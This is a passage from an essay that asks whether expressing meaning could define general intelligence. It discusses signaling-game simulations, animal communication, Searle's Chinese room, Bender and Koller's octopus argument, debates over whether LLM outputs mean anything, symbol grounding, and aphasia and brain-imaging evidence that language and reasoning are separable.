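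We can't tell from the theorem how long this takes. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) found that the success rate was typically above 99.9% after a million rounds. In three of his 1,000 runs it was still below 80% by then, though these runs also succeeded eventually. A million rounds would be too many for people like the sexton, but people learn better than the urn model does. In the experiments of *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups of people quickly developed signaling conventions.

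### Where the learning gets stuck

With more than two states, the urns can settle on a bad code. Barrett counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80% after a million rounds. 9.6% of runs failed with three each of states, signals and acts, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight.

In one failed run with three states, the sender used two of the signals as synonyms for the first state and the remaining signal for both of the others. The receiver could only guess which act to choose when it got the shared signal, so the players succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Neither could improve without the other changing too. More practice hardly helps. With four states, 19 of 100 runs were still failures after a hundred million rounds. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that for any number of states and signals the expected payoff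 rises on average and settles down, but the players can end up with an imperfect code like this one.

Unequal probabilities cause a different problem. If one state occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always prepares for that state will be right 90% of the time, and so has little pressure to learn a code. Barrett tried three states with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and none of 100 runs reached a perfect code. In 37 of them the success rate was about 80%, which a receiver could match without looking at the signals.

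In 1996, Skyrms claimed that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty". He withdrew this in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of the finished book, writing "I was wrong." Natural selection can take the place of learning in the game, with successful strategies having more offspring. But even with three equally likely states, 4.7% of simulations of selection ended in an imperfect code.

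These failures limit the second premise but don't overturn it, because fixing them doesn't take intelligence either. With four states, the share of successful runs rose from 78% to 99% when Barrett's players also removed a ball after each failure. Too much punishment can interfere with learning, and with eight states it worked better to add two balls for a success and remove one for a failure. Spare signals also help. In Skyrms's evolutionary version, a little random mutation seems to be enough to clear up the imperfect codes with three states. He also points out that a rare state can matter a great deal, since predators may seldom appear but an animal that ignores warnings about them will not survive long.

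### Bacteria, bees and monkeys

Many bacteria release a particular molecule and respond to its concentration. The molecule drifts away when there are few bacteria but builds up when there are many, and they then start doing something that benefits them only in large numbers, such as glowing or attacking a host. Skyrms notes that each bacterium in such a system is both sender and receiver.

A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and dances on the comb. The angle of its straight run indicates the food's direction relative to the sun, and the length of the run indicates the distance. Other bees follow the dance and then fly out to look. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. According to a biology textbook published by Macmillan, they climb the nearest tree when they hear the leopard call and look up at the sky when they hear the hawk call. The textbook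 considers it debatable whether the calls or the bees' dance amount to language, but both are clearly thin expression.

Bacteria are the best evidence of how little thin expression needs, because nobody supposes that a bacterium is trying to tell its neighbours anything. A vervet monkey may understand much more about what it is doing, so we can't tell from its calls alone how much of that understanding is needed to make them.

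### Does thin expression deserve the name?

A critic can accept all this and deny the first premise by arguing that thin expression is not the expression of a *meaning*. Grice gave one reason for this view. In his day people put on tail coats before going to dances, so anyone who saw a man putting one on could tell where he was going. Putting on the coat reliably gave others information they could act on, but it didn't mean "I am going to a dance". Grice considered requiring the connection to come from the sign's use in communication, but thought this would make the explanation circular.

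The signalling game avoids the circularity because it describes communication entirely by who sees what, who acts and who benefits, without mentioning meaning. It also distinguishes tail coats from the sexton's signals. Men would have worn tail coats to dances even if no onlooker had ever drawn the conclusion. The sexton's urns gain balls only when the colonists act correctly on his signals, so his code exists because of its effect on the receiver. To exclude tail coats, the definition of thin expression must also require that a signal exist for this reason.

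Simple signals can also be wrong, and Grice used this possibility of error to distinguish a bus bell from spots. Godfrey-Smith discusses a male vervet that gave false alarm calls to hinder a rival's arrival. The call keeps working because monkeys mostly give it when there is a predator. False calls exploit that practice and would destroy it if they became too common. On this account, a call can be false even if the monkey doesn't intend to deceive. Skyrms concludes that all meaning is natural meaning. He thinks the difference Grice noticed is real but lies between conventional and unconventional meaning, and that evolution and learning can produce conventions without help.

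Still, thin expression lacks much of what we usually associate with meaning. Once the sexton and colonists have a code, one lantern can be read as the statement "They are coming by land" or the order "Guard the road", and nothing in this simple game makes it one rather than the other. Godfrey-Smith reports the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that simple signs both state and direct at once. The game also has no difference between what a signal usually means and what a sender means by it on a particular occasion. Someone who remarks "Lovely weather" in a downpour relies on that difference, and Grice thought that the speaker's meaning on the occasion was the more basic of the two. Stegmann (2018) writes in *The Content of Animal Signals* that the nature of the information in animal signals is not well understood, and that some researchers would rather drop the idea.

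The Hinternet (2025), an online magazine, makes a different objection, arguing that language is mainly for sharing feelings and that passing on information is a late, specialised use. Its example is lovers who say "I'm cleepy" instead of "I'm sleepy" to express affection. This is a good reason not to equate human talk with lantern signals, but it doesn't show that expression takes more intelligence. The essay accepts that a touch could convey the same affection, and that other primates maintain their bonds by grooming.

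It is therefore reasonable to count thin expression as meaning in a modest sense. Anyone who disagrees will have to define general intelligence by thick expression instead.

### Does a speaker need a theory of other minds?

Thick expression looks much more demanding. If I tell you that it is raining, on Grice's analysis I *intend* you to *recognise* that I *want* you to *believe* that it is raining. These are four nested mental states. Grice worried that he had described "too sophisticated a state to be found in a language-destitute creature".

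Richard Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, describes a problem with the usual reading of Grice. On that reading, a communicator needs a concept of belief, the ability to make complex inferences about other people's goals, and the ability to think deeply nested thoughts. But many philosophers also believe that children develop sophisticated thought partly by communicating with others. These views can't both be right, because children can't acquire through communication what they already need in order to communicate.

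Some researchers reply that even infants understand that other people can have false beliefs, as several experiments that don't require speech seem to show. Moore instead requires less of the speaker. He keeps Grice's definition, in which a speaker wants a response from a hearer and wants the hearer to recognise this, and adds that the speaker must not be trying to deceive the hearer about either intention. The response doesn't have to be a belief. Someone who shouts "Don't touch me!" wants the other person to stop doing something, and someone who points may only want another person to look at an object. Such a speaker needs some grasp of what others are trying to do and of what they have and haven't seen, but may not understand that beliefs can be false.

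Chimpanzees seem to have this more limited understanding. Moore cites experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees preferred food that a dominant one had not seen, and others in which chimpanzees learned how to use a tool by watching someone try and fail. Orang-utans and bonobos have pointed out a hidden tool to an experimenter who needed it to feed them. The recognition that Grice requires may not be difficult to bring about either. Moore's *Convergent Minds* (2017) argues that intentionally addressing the act to someone is enough.

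Other researchers think that apes lack what thick expression needs. The psychologist Michael Tomasello denies that they communicate in Grice's way, and Scott-Phillips concludes that their communication probably doesn't rest on the same social understanding as human communication. One piece of evidence is that apes find it hard to understand pointing. Moore, in *Evidence and Interpretation in Great Ape Gestural Communication*, thinks this is more likely because they have trouble keeping track of what they and the person pointing both know than because they fail to understand communicative intentions. *Ostensive communication in great apes* (2026), however, argues that apes have evolved ways of managing each other's attention that have the structure Grice described.

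Success alone can't show whether an ape expresses a meaning by pointing. An ape that has learned that pointing brings food would go on pointing, just as the sexton's urns go on producing the signal that worked. A better test is whether the ape adjusts to its audience in a new situation, for instance by moving to where the experimenter can see it or by trying a different gesture when the first one fails. An animal that does this is solving a problem, because it has a goal, notices an obstacle and finds another way to reach the goal. Even Moore's reduced version of thick expression therefore requires much more than the urns have, though it may require much less than an adult's understanding of other minds.

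### Sentences that nobody has used before

Supporters of the second definition could reply that lanterns and alarm calls are poor models of human language. People constantly produce and understand sentences they have never met, and there is no limit to how many they could produce. Urns can't do that if every state needs its own signal. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, as Block supposed in his lookup-table calculation, a learner that met a new one every second would need about 32 million years to meet them all.

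The usual solution is to build messages out of parts. Ten words for animals and ten for places can be combined into a hundred messages, but a learner needs to learn only twenty words. Barrett describes a version of the signalling game in which simple learners develop messages of more than one term, with a grammar based on word order. But according to *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the standard learners coordinate well without retaining the partial information that each component carries. They treat "leopard, north" as one long name, so they learn nothing about "north" that they could use in other messages. The paper constructs other learners that do retain this information. Productivity therefore requires a better learning mechanism than the basic urns, though not necessarily one with intentions.

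An unlimited supply of new messages doesn't take much intelligence either. A bee's dance can give the way to a patch of flowers that no bee has ever visited, because direction and distance can vary continuously. Unlike the bee's dance, human language can be about any subject. This seems to take more intelligence, because the signals also have to be reliable. A nurse needs grammar to write that a patient stopped taking his tablets because they made him dizzy, but she first has to find out what happened and why. Someone who sends reliable new messages on every subject has to be able to find things out on every subject.

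The intelligence behind a message need not be the sender's. A telephone carries reliable information about medicine, football or the neighbours, in sentences that nobody has used before, and people act on it, but the intelligence belongs to the caller. So even if we require an unlimited range of subjects, expressing meaning in this thin sense cannot be a criterion of general intelligence, because a telephone would meet it. We could exclude the telephone by requiring the sender to work out for itself what is true and worth saying, but that would be a requirement to solve problems rather than to express meaning.

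Thick expression excludes the telephone, which has no intentions, along with the urns and the bacteria. A creature that expresses meanings this way must have goals, some grasp of what its audience is doing and has noticed, and some ability to choose a means that will work on that audience. These abilities are useful far beyond communication, so thick expression may well require part of general intelligence. If Moore is right, though, an orang-utan pointing at a hidden tool already has that part.

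## Whether language models mean what they say

An orang-utan that points at a hidden tool seems to want something from the person watching. An LLM can write a page about the same tool, including how to make one, but it is far from clear that the model wants anything. If we defined general intelligence as expressing meaning, we would have to decide whether that page expresses any. Philosophers debated a version of this question decades before LLMs existed.

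### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more sheets, and the rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the sheets stories and questions, and call what he returns answers. After a while his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

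His target was the claim that certain programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood stories. In one such story, a man storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt to a crisp. Schank's programs could work out that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention this. Searle's case against calling that understanding comes down to four steps:

1. A computer program handles symbols by their shapes alone.
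2. Understanding a language requires knowing what its words mean.
3. The man in the room does everything the program does, and he doesn't know what any of the Chinese words mean.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding a language.

Searle later restated this as a "Derivation from Axioms", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls it. The room supports the axiom that syntax (rules for handling symbols) is not sufficient for semantics (what the symbols mean). Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered the brain a machine, and he thought another machine with the same causal powers would think too.

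According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. This suits functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, whatever they are made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies functionalism as Searle's wider target. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so the system would not understand it either.

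That last inference is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can do something that the person cannot. My immune system, for example, can tell one virus from another, and I can't. Searle considered the suggestion that a Chinese subsystem inside the man understands what the man doesn't. He replied that the subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", but that is just what his opponents deny. He complained in turn that their only reason for crediting the system with understanding was that it gave the right answers. Both complaints seem fair, and neither side has resolved the dispute since.

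The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal links to things. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before.

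Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that the rule book in Searle's Chinese room must contain a general method, because someone outside could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers and no finite book can list all the answers. Choi counts a system as knowing a subject if a description of fixed length lets it produce an unlimited number of independent, correct outputs. This is a good reason not to picture the room as Block's lookup table. Choi also claims to refute Searle's axiom that syntax is not sufficient for meaning, wherever we can specify what a correct answer is. But this refutation defines meaning as an arrangement of operations that yields correct answers. Searle assumed from the start that the room gives correct answers, so he would reject that definition.

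### The octopus

Searle assumed that a system could perform perfectly without understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made the riskier claim that if a system had access only to the form of language, its performance would eventually reveal that it did not understand. They define form as marks, sounds or bytes, meaning as the relation between a form and the communicative intent someone uses it to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the form.

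In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies and notices which words turn up in similar contexts. It has never seen any of the things the messages are about, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

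Bender and Koller think the octopus would manage small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus might succeed by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A would find this reply sensible, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. They argue that the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer requires connecting the words with real sticks and bears.

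Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt produced advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. The model's completions of "Three plus five equals" included seven, six and ten. They argued that no model trained purely to predict text could do this sum.

Later models do much better. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reran 80 questions, most of them from a test two years earlier, and found fewer bizarre answers and subtler mistakes. Today's models easily add three and five and can discuss catapult design at length. The right answer to the bear question depends on the species, since the usual North American advice is to fight back against a black bear but play dead if a brown bear attacks. Models get this right if the question specifies the bear.

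The prediction failed partly because Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to handle the new things people constantly say. A learner that picks up general methods doesn't need to, just as Choi's rule book doesn't need to list every sum. The octopus also overheard only two people, whereas an LLM's training text includes safety leaflets about bears and instructions for building things. The amount of text plainly affects how well a system answers, although Bender and Koller held that it makes no difference. They may be right that it doesn't affect whether the system grasps meaning.

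Bender and Koller's principle that nobody can learn meaning from form alone is harder to test on current models, because developers train them on more than form, including people's ratings of their answers and, for some models, pictures. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a note on teaching the argument, takes it to cover GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 as well. But Bender and Koller allow that a system can learn some meaning from text that comes with something else, such as program code with unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input.

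*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the octopus story is most persuasive if we assume that only causal or informational contact can connect words to things. Some philosophers appeal to structure instead. For instance, the relations among a model's internal states for colour words might mirror the relations among the colours. But one pattern can fit many things, just as an unlabelled map could fit several coastlines.

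### The missing intentions

More recently, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argued in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and beliefs. They claim that LLMs lack these, so what LLMs write means nothing, however useful it is. Their argument doesn't depend on the models failing at anything.

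The main evidence offered for the first premise is ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume that is what she meant. Most of us would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the evidence available to everyone around her pointed to the other meaning. The intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that her concept of the animal, rather than of the equipment, led her to speak.

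Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how a model processes text. Software first cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. Training then rewards the model for predicting numbers, and the same kind of network could instead predict protein structures. They think the model has, at most, beliefs about which pieces tend to follow which.

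The point about "bat" is not very strong, because the number assigned to the word is only the starting point. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the network turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then computes further vectors that depend on the context. "Bat" after a sentence about caves therefore leads to different internal states from "bat" after a sentence about cricket. This does not answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection that any set of vectors is open to endless interpretations. If a community's language had the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and its texts had exactly the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with exactly the same values as one trained on English, so the meanings would make no difference to the model.

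Bennett reaches the same conclusion by considering what motivates a speaker. He argues that intentions come from preferences and preferences from feelings, and that two creatures can mean things to each other only if their feelings and experiences are similar enough to give them roughly equivalent symbols. An LLM has no feelings to motivate it, so any impetus comes from our prompts, and he compares talking to one with a cat attacking its own reflection. The requirement of similar feelings seems too strong. If astronomers received a signal from very alien creatures listing the prime numbers, it would be odd to say that the senders could not have meant anything to us by it because their feelings were nothing like ours.

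### Meanings borrowed from other people

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that meanings "ain't in the head". He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell them apart. He also imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical makeup. A person on Earth and a double on that planet could be in the same internal state and yet refer to different liquids when they say "water". The imaginary language of Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore doesn't settle whether language models mean what they say, because identical internal states can go with different meanings in people too, and nobody concludes from this that people's words are meaningless.

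Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this view to LLMs. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This is all she believes about Peano, and it is false, because Gödel proved it. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. An LLM also gets its words from people who used them to refer to things. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), arguing that we should not apply a theory of reference designed around human psychology to machines. They propose that a name that a system uses refers to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training, and that this requires no intention.

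Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to borrow it. They quote Saul Kripke, a founder of this tradition, who pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. They also object that Cappelen and Dever's rule can pick out the wrong person when people share a name, as millions of men called Muhammad do. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the name in the training text, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a problem for the rule as it stands, but less of a problem for the general view, because a community's conventions also allow context to determine which Muhammad a sentence is about.

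Putnam's own examples are awkward for anyone citing him in support of this view. In 1981 he imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and denied that the ant had depicted him. He also denied that a machine with no sense organs, built only to play Turing's game, would refer to anything, because two such machines could keep chatting in the same way if the rest of the world disappeared. An LLM has more connection to the world than that machine, and more connection to what it writes about than the ant had to Churchill, because it learned from text that people wrote about the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning, since it preserves hers. But most of what an LLM writes is new, so it has no earlier author whose meaning it could preserve.

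Whether language models mean what they say matters less to a definition of general intelligence than it might seem. If a community's use of words is enough to give an LLM's words their meaning, that meaning comes from other people, and a system could have it without being intelligent. In the same way, Lucy's sentence is about Peano even though she knows nothing about him.

### Connecting words to the world

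In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you know no language and have to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. You look up one string of shapes and find more strings of shapes, and looking those up only leads to others. The symbols mean something to people who already know Chinese, but nothing in the dictionary connects them to things for you. Harnad thought the problem was solvable and proposed using a neural network to connect some of the symbols to the senses, then building the rest from those.

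Harnad also distinguishes versions of Turing's test. The text-only version, which he calls T2, requires a system to be indistinguishable from a human pen pal, for a lifetime if necessary. The robotic version, T3, adds everything people can do with objects, such as recognising a coconut, naming it and cracking it open. Harnad suspects that only a system with the abilities T3 tests could pass T2, because a pen pal can ask about anything that people see and do. He also thinks the Chinese room argument works only against a computer that passes T2 by running a program. Searle could do all the computer's symbol handling without understanding the symbols, but a robot's camera does something other than handle symbols, and if Searle did that part himself, he would see the coconut.

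Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the grounding problem to networks that compute with vectors and argue that some LLMs can solve it without a body. They distinguish five things called grounding, including links to the senses and links between speakers, and say the important one is referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and what it is about. They argue that this connection comes from the right causal history, which training on human feedback can supply. Roughly, when people prefer true answers about Paris to false ones, training strengthens internal states that carry correct information about Paris. Those states then exist partly because they carry that information, much as the sexton's lantern code exists because it led the colonists to the right place.

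If this is right, adding a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Pictures are only more data unless training connects the model's resulting states to the things pictured. But Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether LLMs understand anything or perform acts such as asserting. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding does at least answer the objection that a model's states have no connection with the world, but it doesn't supply the intentions that thick expression requires.

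### What would count against each view

No conversation could have changed Searle's mind about an LLM. He agreed that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, but only until we learned that a formal program was producing the behaviour. Evidence that a computer has the brain's relevant causal powers could count against him. He said that which materials could have these powers was an empirical question, but he offered no test for them.

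Bender and Koller took more of a risk by proposing to train a model on program code alone, without any inputs or outputs, and then ask it to run a program. They also discussed systems that learn to translate from unpaired texts in two languages. If these became as accurate as systems that learn from paired translations, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Translation accuracy is therefore not really a test of their conclusion, because they could choose either interpretation after seeing the result.

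Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is more open to evidence than the title of their paper suggests. On their account, an implicit belief is a set of internal units that correspond to things and vary with the properties of those things, and an implicit intention is a link from such units to behaviour. Researchers can look for both in a network. If they found one state for the animal bat and another for the cricket bat, each tracking facts about its subject and affecting what the model writes, the premise would be hard to defend. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that the states track facts about text rather than about the things themselves. Bennett says language models lack something like human feelings and an ability to learn from much less data, so a machine with both would meet his main objections.

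Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no clear argument that LLMs can have even a minimal intention to take part in a linguistic community, though they see no clear argument against it either. A good argument against it, together with Kripke's point about the aardvark, would defeat their position. Coelho Mollo and Millière's case depends on what training rewarded. If raters mostly preferred answers that sounded confident, true or not, the resulting states would exist because they suited the raters' tastes, not because they tracked facts about Paris.

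### Theorems and thermostats

Suppose an LLM writes a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before, and a separate program checks every step and finds no mistakes. In Searle's view, the computer understands "exactly nothing", which is what he wrote about Schank's computer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not even grant that the "and" in the proof means *and*. They accept that a model might follow the logical rules for the word perfectly, inferring "A and B" from the two statements A and B, and inferring either statement from "A and B". But an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, so they think the pattern alone doesn't make the word express anything.

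None of this affects the proof. Mathematicians can read it, supply the meaning themselves and learn that the theorem is true, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people gain knowledge from LLMs in this way. The checking program could also verify the proof without interpreting the symbols. Someone who defines general intelligence by meaning in this strict sense would have to say that the proof is no evidence of general intelligence, and that designing a bridge and diagnosing a rare disease would be no evidence either.

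A looser sense of expressing meaning includes far too much. A thermostat sends a signal when the room is cold, the boiler acts on it, and the signal exists because of what the boiler does with it, so even a thermostat expresses meaning in a thin sense. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He argued that if McCarthy was right, strong AI could not be a science of the mind, because it would give no way to distinguish minds from thermostats and livers. Whether or not Searle was right, a thermostat isn't generally intelligent, because it can only control the heating.

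Even under an intermediate sense of meaning, a model could mean what it says without being generally intelligent. Coelho Mollo and Millière's referential grounding demands more than a thermostat's signal but doesn't require feelings or a brain. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, they allow that some models can achieve it in limited domains even without human feedback. A model that could only discuss chess, but whose words really were about chess pieces, would mean what it said and be no more general than Deep Blue.

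## Language and thought as separate abilities

So far, the examples of expression without much intelligence have been urns, bees, chatbots and imaginary machines. People are a better test because, in most of us, speaking and thinking develop together and each seems to need the other. If some people speak well but reason badly, and others reason well with almost no language, then neither ability can consist in the other.

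### Babbling

In *Better Babblers*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treats knowing how to write as knowing how to correlate words. At the lowest order, a writer knows which words are common. At the next, the writer knows which word tends to follow another, then which third word tends to follow the first two, and so on. Larger units also correlate, so a writer knows which kind of sentence usually follows another. A program can learn the low-order correlations by counting occurrences in a large body of text. Hanson thinks an important part of human knowledge consists of very high-order correlations, which come from a deeper understanding of a subject and can't be reduced to low-order ones.

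Hanson calls talk that relies mostly on low-order correlations "babbling". A student who knows only that "higher prices" usually goes with "lower sales", for example, could write a passable paragraph about markets. But the same student would go wrong on an exam question about why ice-cream sellers raised their prices in a heatwave and still sold more. Hanson says most of his students get such questions wrong. He also counts most polite conversation and inspirational lectures as babbling, though he doesn't think babbling is meaningless.

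Sarah Constantin (2019), in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, applied the idea to GPT-2, which OpenAI had just announced. The published samples looked normal to her when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she noticed that the unicorns in a news story were named after their "distinctive horn" but had four horns, and that in a fantasy battle the morning mist cleared as the day turned to dusk. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot", and that people who aren't concentrating probably produce words much as GPT-2 does.

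Neither essay reports a study. Hanson gives his impression of eighteen years of student essays, without any counts. Constantin has slightly more evidence. She interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright to her, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem, and those who solved it had seemed no brighter in conversation. However, she doesn't say how many applicants she interviewed, and she alone judged how bright they seemed. Some readers replied that they can easily tell from casual talk who is clever. Constantin accepted that her experience was probably less universal than she had assumed, and suspected that these readers ask more probing questions than she does. If so, she had observed only that friendly conversation reveals little about reasoning, as we would expect if such conversation requires only weak communicative competence.

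Babbling doesn't show that a person can't think. General intelligence is an ability, and people keep their abilities when they aren't using them, as a pianist does while asleep. A student who babbles about markets may still be able to plan a journey or mend a bicycle, and someone who babbles because they aren't concentrating can usually start concentrating. GPT-2, however, had no more careful way of writing to switch to.

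### Fluent speech with poor reasoning

Better evidence comes from medical conditions in which people have trouble reasoning although their language is largely intact. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) point to several in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes intellectual disability, know what words mean and how to put them together, though careful tests can find subtle problems in their language. Schizophrenia and some brain injuries can also disturb reasoning without taking away vocabulary or grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues also list Down syndrome, a less convincing example because many people with it have particular trouble with grammar. They conclude that having language doesn't automatically bring the ability to think.

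Wernicke's aphasia usually follows damage towards the back of the left temporal lobe. People who have it speak easily, with normal rhythm and mostly normal grammar, but what they say often conveys very little, and many of them don't notice. *From thought to language* (2026) attributes this to a failure to link words with concepts rather than to a disorder of the ideas themselves. The condition is therefore not an example of fluent language with impaired thought, and anyone who judged these people's thinking by their speech would badly underestimate it.

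Williams syndrome shows that a person can have near-normal grammar and vocabulary but reasoning well below normal. People with the syndrome still recognise their friends, follow stories and make plans, so they are not cases of speech without thought.

### Thought without language

Aphasia is a loss of language, usually after a stroke. People with its most severe form, global aphasia, can produce and understand only a few words.

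*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) reports on three men with severe aphasia and extensive damage to the left half of the brain, where most people's language areas are. The men understood the words "lion", "hunted" and "man", but they could not tell "the lion hunted the man" from "the man hunted the lion". Yet they could solve both 52 − 11 and 11 − 52, which also differ only in the order of their parts.

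More recently, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested logic in two people whose strokes had severely damaged their speech and comprehension. In one game, the participants saw two lists of numbers and had to find the rule that turned the first into the second, such as reversing the order or removing every number above a certain value. They then applied the rule to new lists. In a simple puzzle of this kind from earlier work, someone who sees 123 followed by 321 should follow 456 with 654 (New York Times, 2024). In the other game, participants chose the pattern that completed a grid of geometric shapes.

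Both people with aphasia did as well as a control group, according to the McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language*, and they could convey the rules they had found with gestures or a sketch. They would fail a typed conversation within a line or two. But someone who sketches a rule for an experimenter to understand is expressing a meaning in the thick sense. These cases are therefore evidence against defining general intelligence by conversation, but less clearly against defining it by the expression of meaning.

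Fedorenko and colleagues list other abilities that some people with severe aphasia keep, including reasoning about causes, working out what someone else believes, and finding their way around. The McGovern Institute notes that specialists have also long known of people with aphasia who still play chess or manage the family's money. Such observations are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but they are closer to ordinary life.

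Studies of larger groups seem to point the other way. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, report that people with worse aphasia tend to do worse on complex reasoning tasks, including Raven's Matrices, a test much like the grid game. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (2025) found that damage to certain language-related areas was associated with trouble doing exact arithmetic. The association disappeared when the researchers controlled for the severity of each person's aphasia, so the problems with numbers and with language occurred together.

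These results don't contradict the individual cases. The language areas lie close to areas that handle other difficult tasks, and a large stroke often damages both. A correlation across a group shows that language and reasoning are usually impaired together, but one well-documented person who has lost language and can still reason is enough to show that they don't have to be. Patients also vary considerably. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes an earlier study of 17 people with global aphasia, some of whom had almost no other cognitive problems, while others were too severely impaired for rehabilitation.

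However, all these people learned to reason before their strokes. Discussing the three men who could still do arithmetic, the British Psychological Society pointed out that a person might need language to acquire mathematical ability but not to keep it. Fedorenko and colleagues respond by citing deaf children who grow up with hearing parents and have little or no access to any language, sometimes for years. This harms the children in many ways and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes. Like the people in Descartes's example, they often invent gestures to communicate with their families, but they still show that a child can learn to reason in complex ways with far less language than most children have.

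### What the brain scans measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels, which rise and fall with the activity of nearby brain cells. Researchers use it to find language areas in healthy people and then check whether those areas are also active during other kinds of thinking.

Researchers have each person read or listen to sentences, and then to something similar that isn't language, such as a list of made-up words like "blunker" and "stowlaf". The areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. This network responds to speech, writing and sign, whether the person is understanding language or producing it. It responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected real words, and more to those lists than to made-up words, which suggests that it handles both sentence structure and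 word meaning.

The same person then does tasks that require thought but little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network is "largely 'silent'" during arithmetic, formal logic, tests of working memory, reading computer code and thinking about other people's mental states. Other areas respond instead. The multiple demand network is active during many kinds of difficult problems, and another set of areas is active during social reasoning.

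Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy people while they solved logic puzzles of varying difficulty. The language network took no part in finding hidden rules or in drawing conclusions from "if-then" statements. The multiple demand network was active in the first task but, unexpectedly, not in the second, so it is unclear which areas handle deduction.

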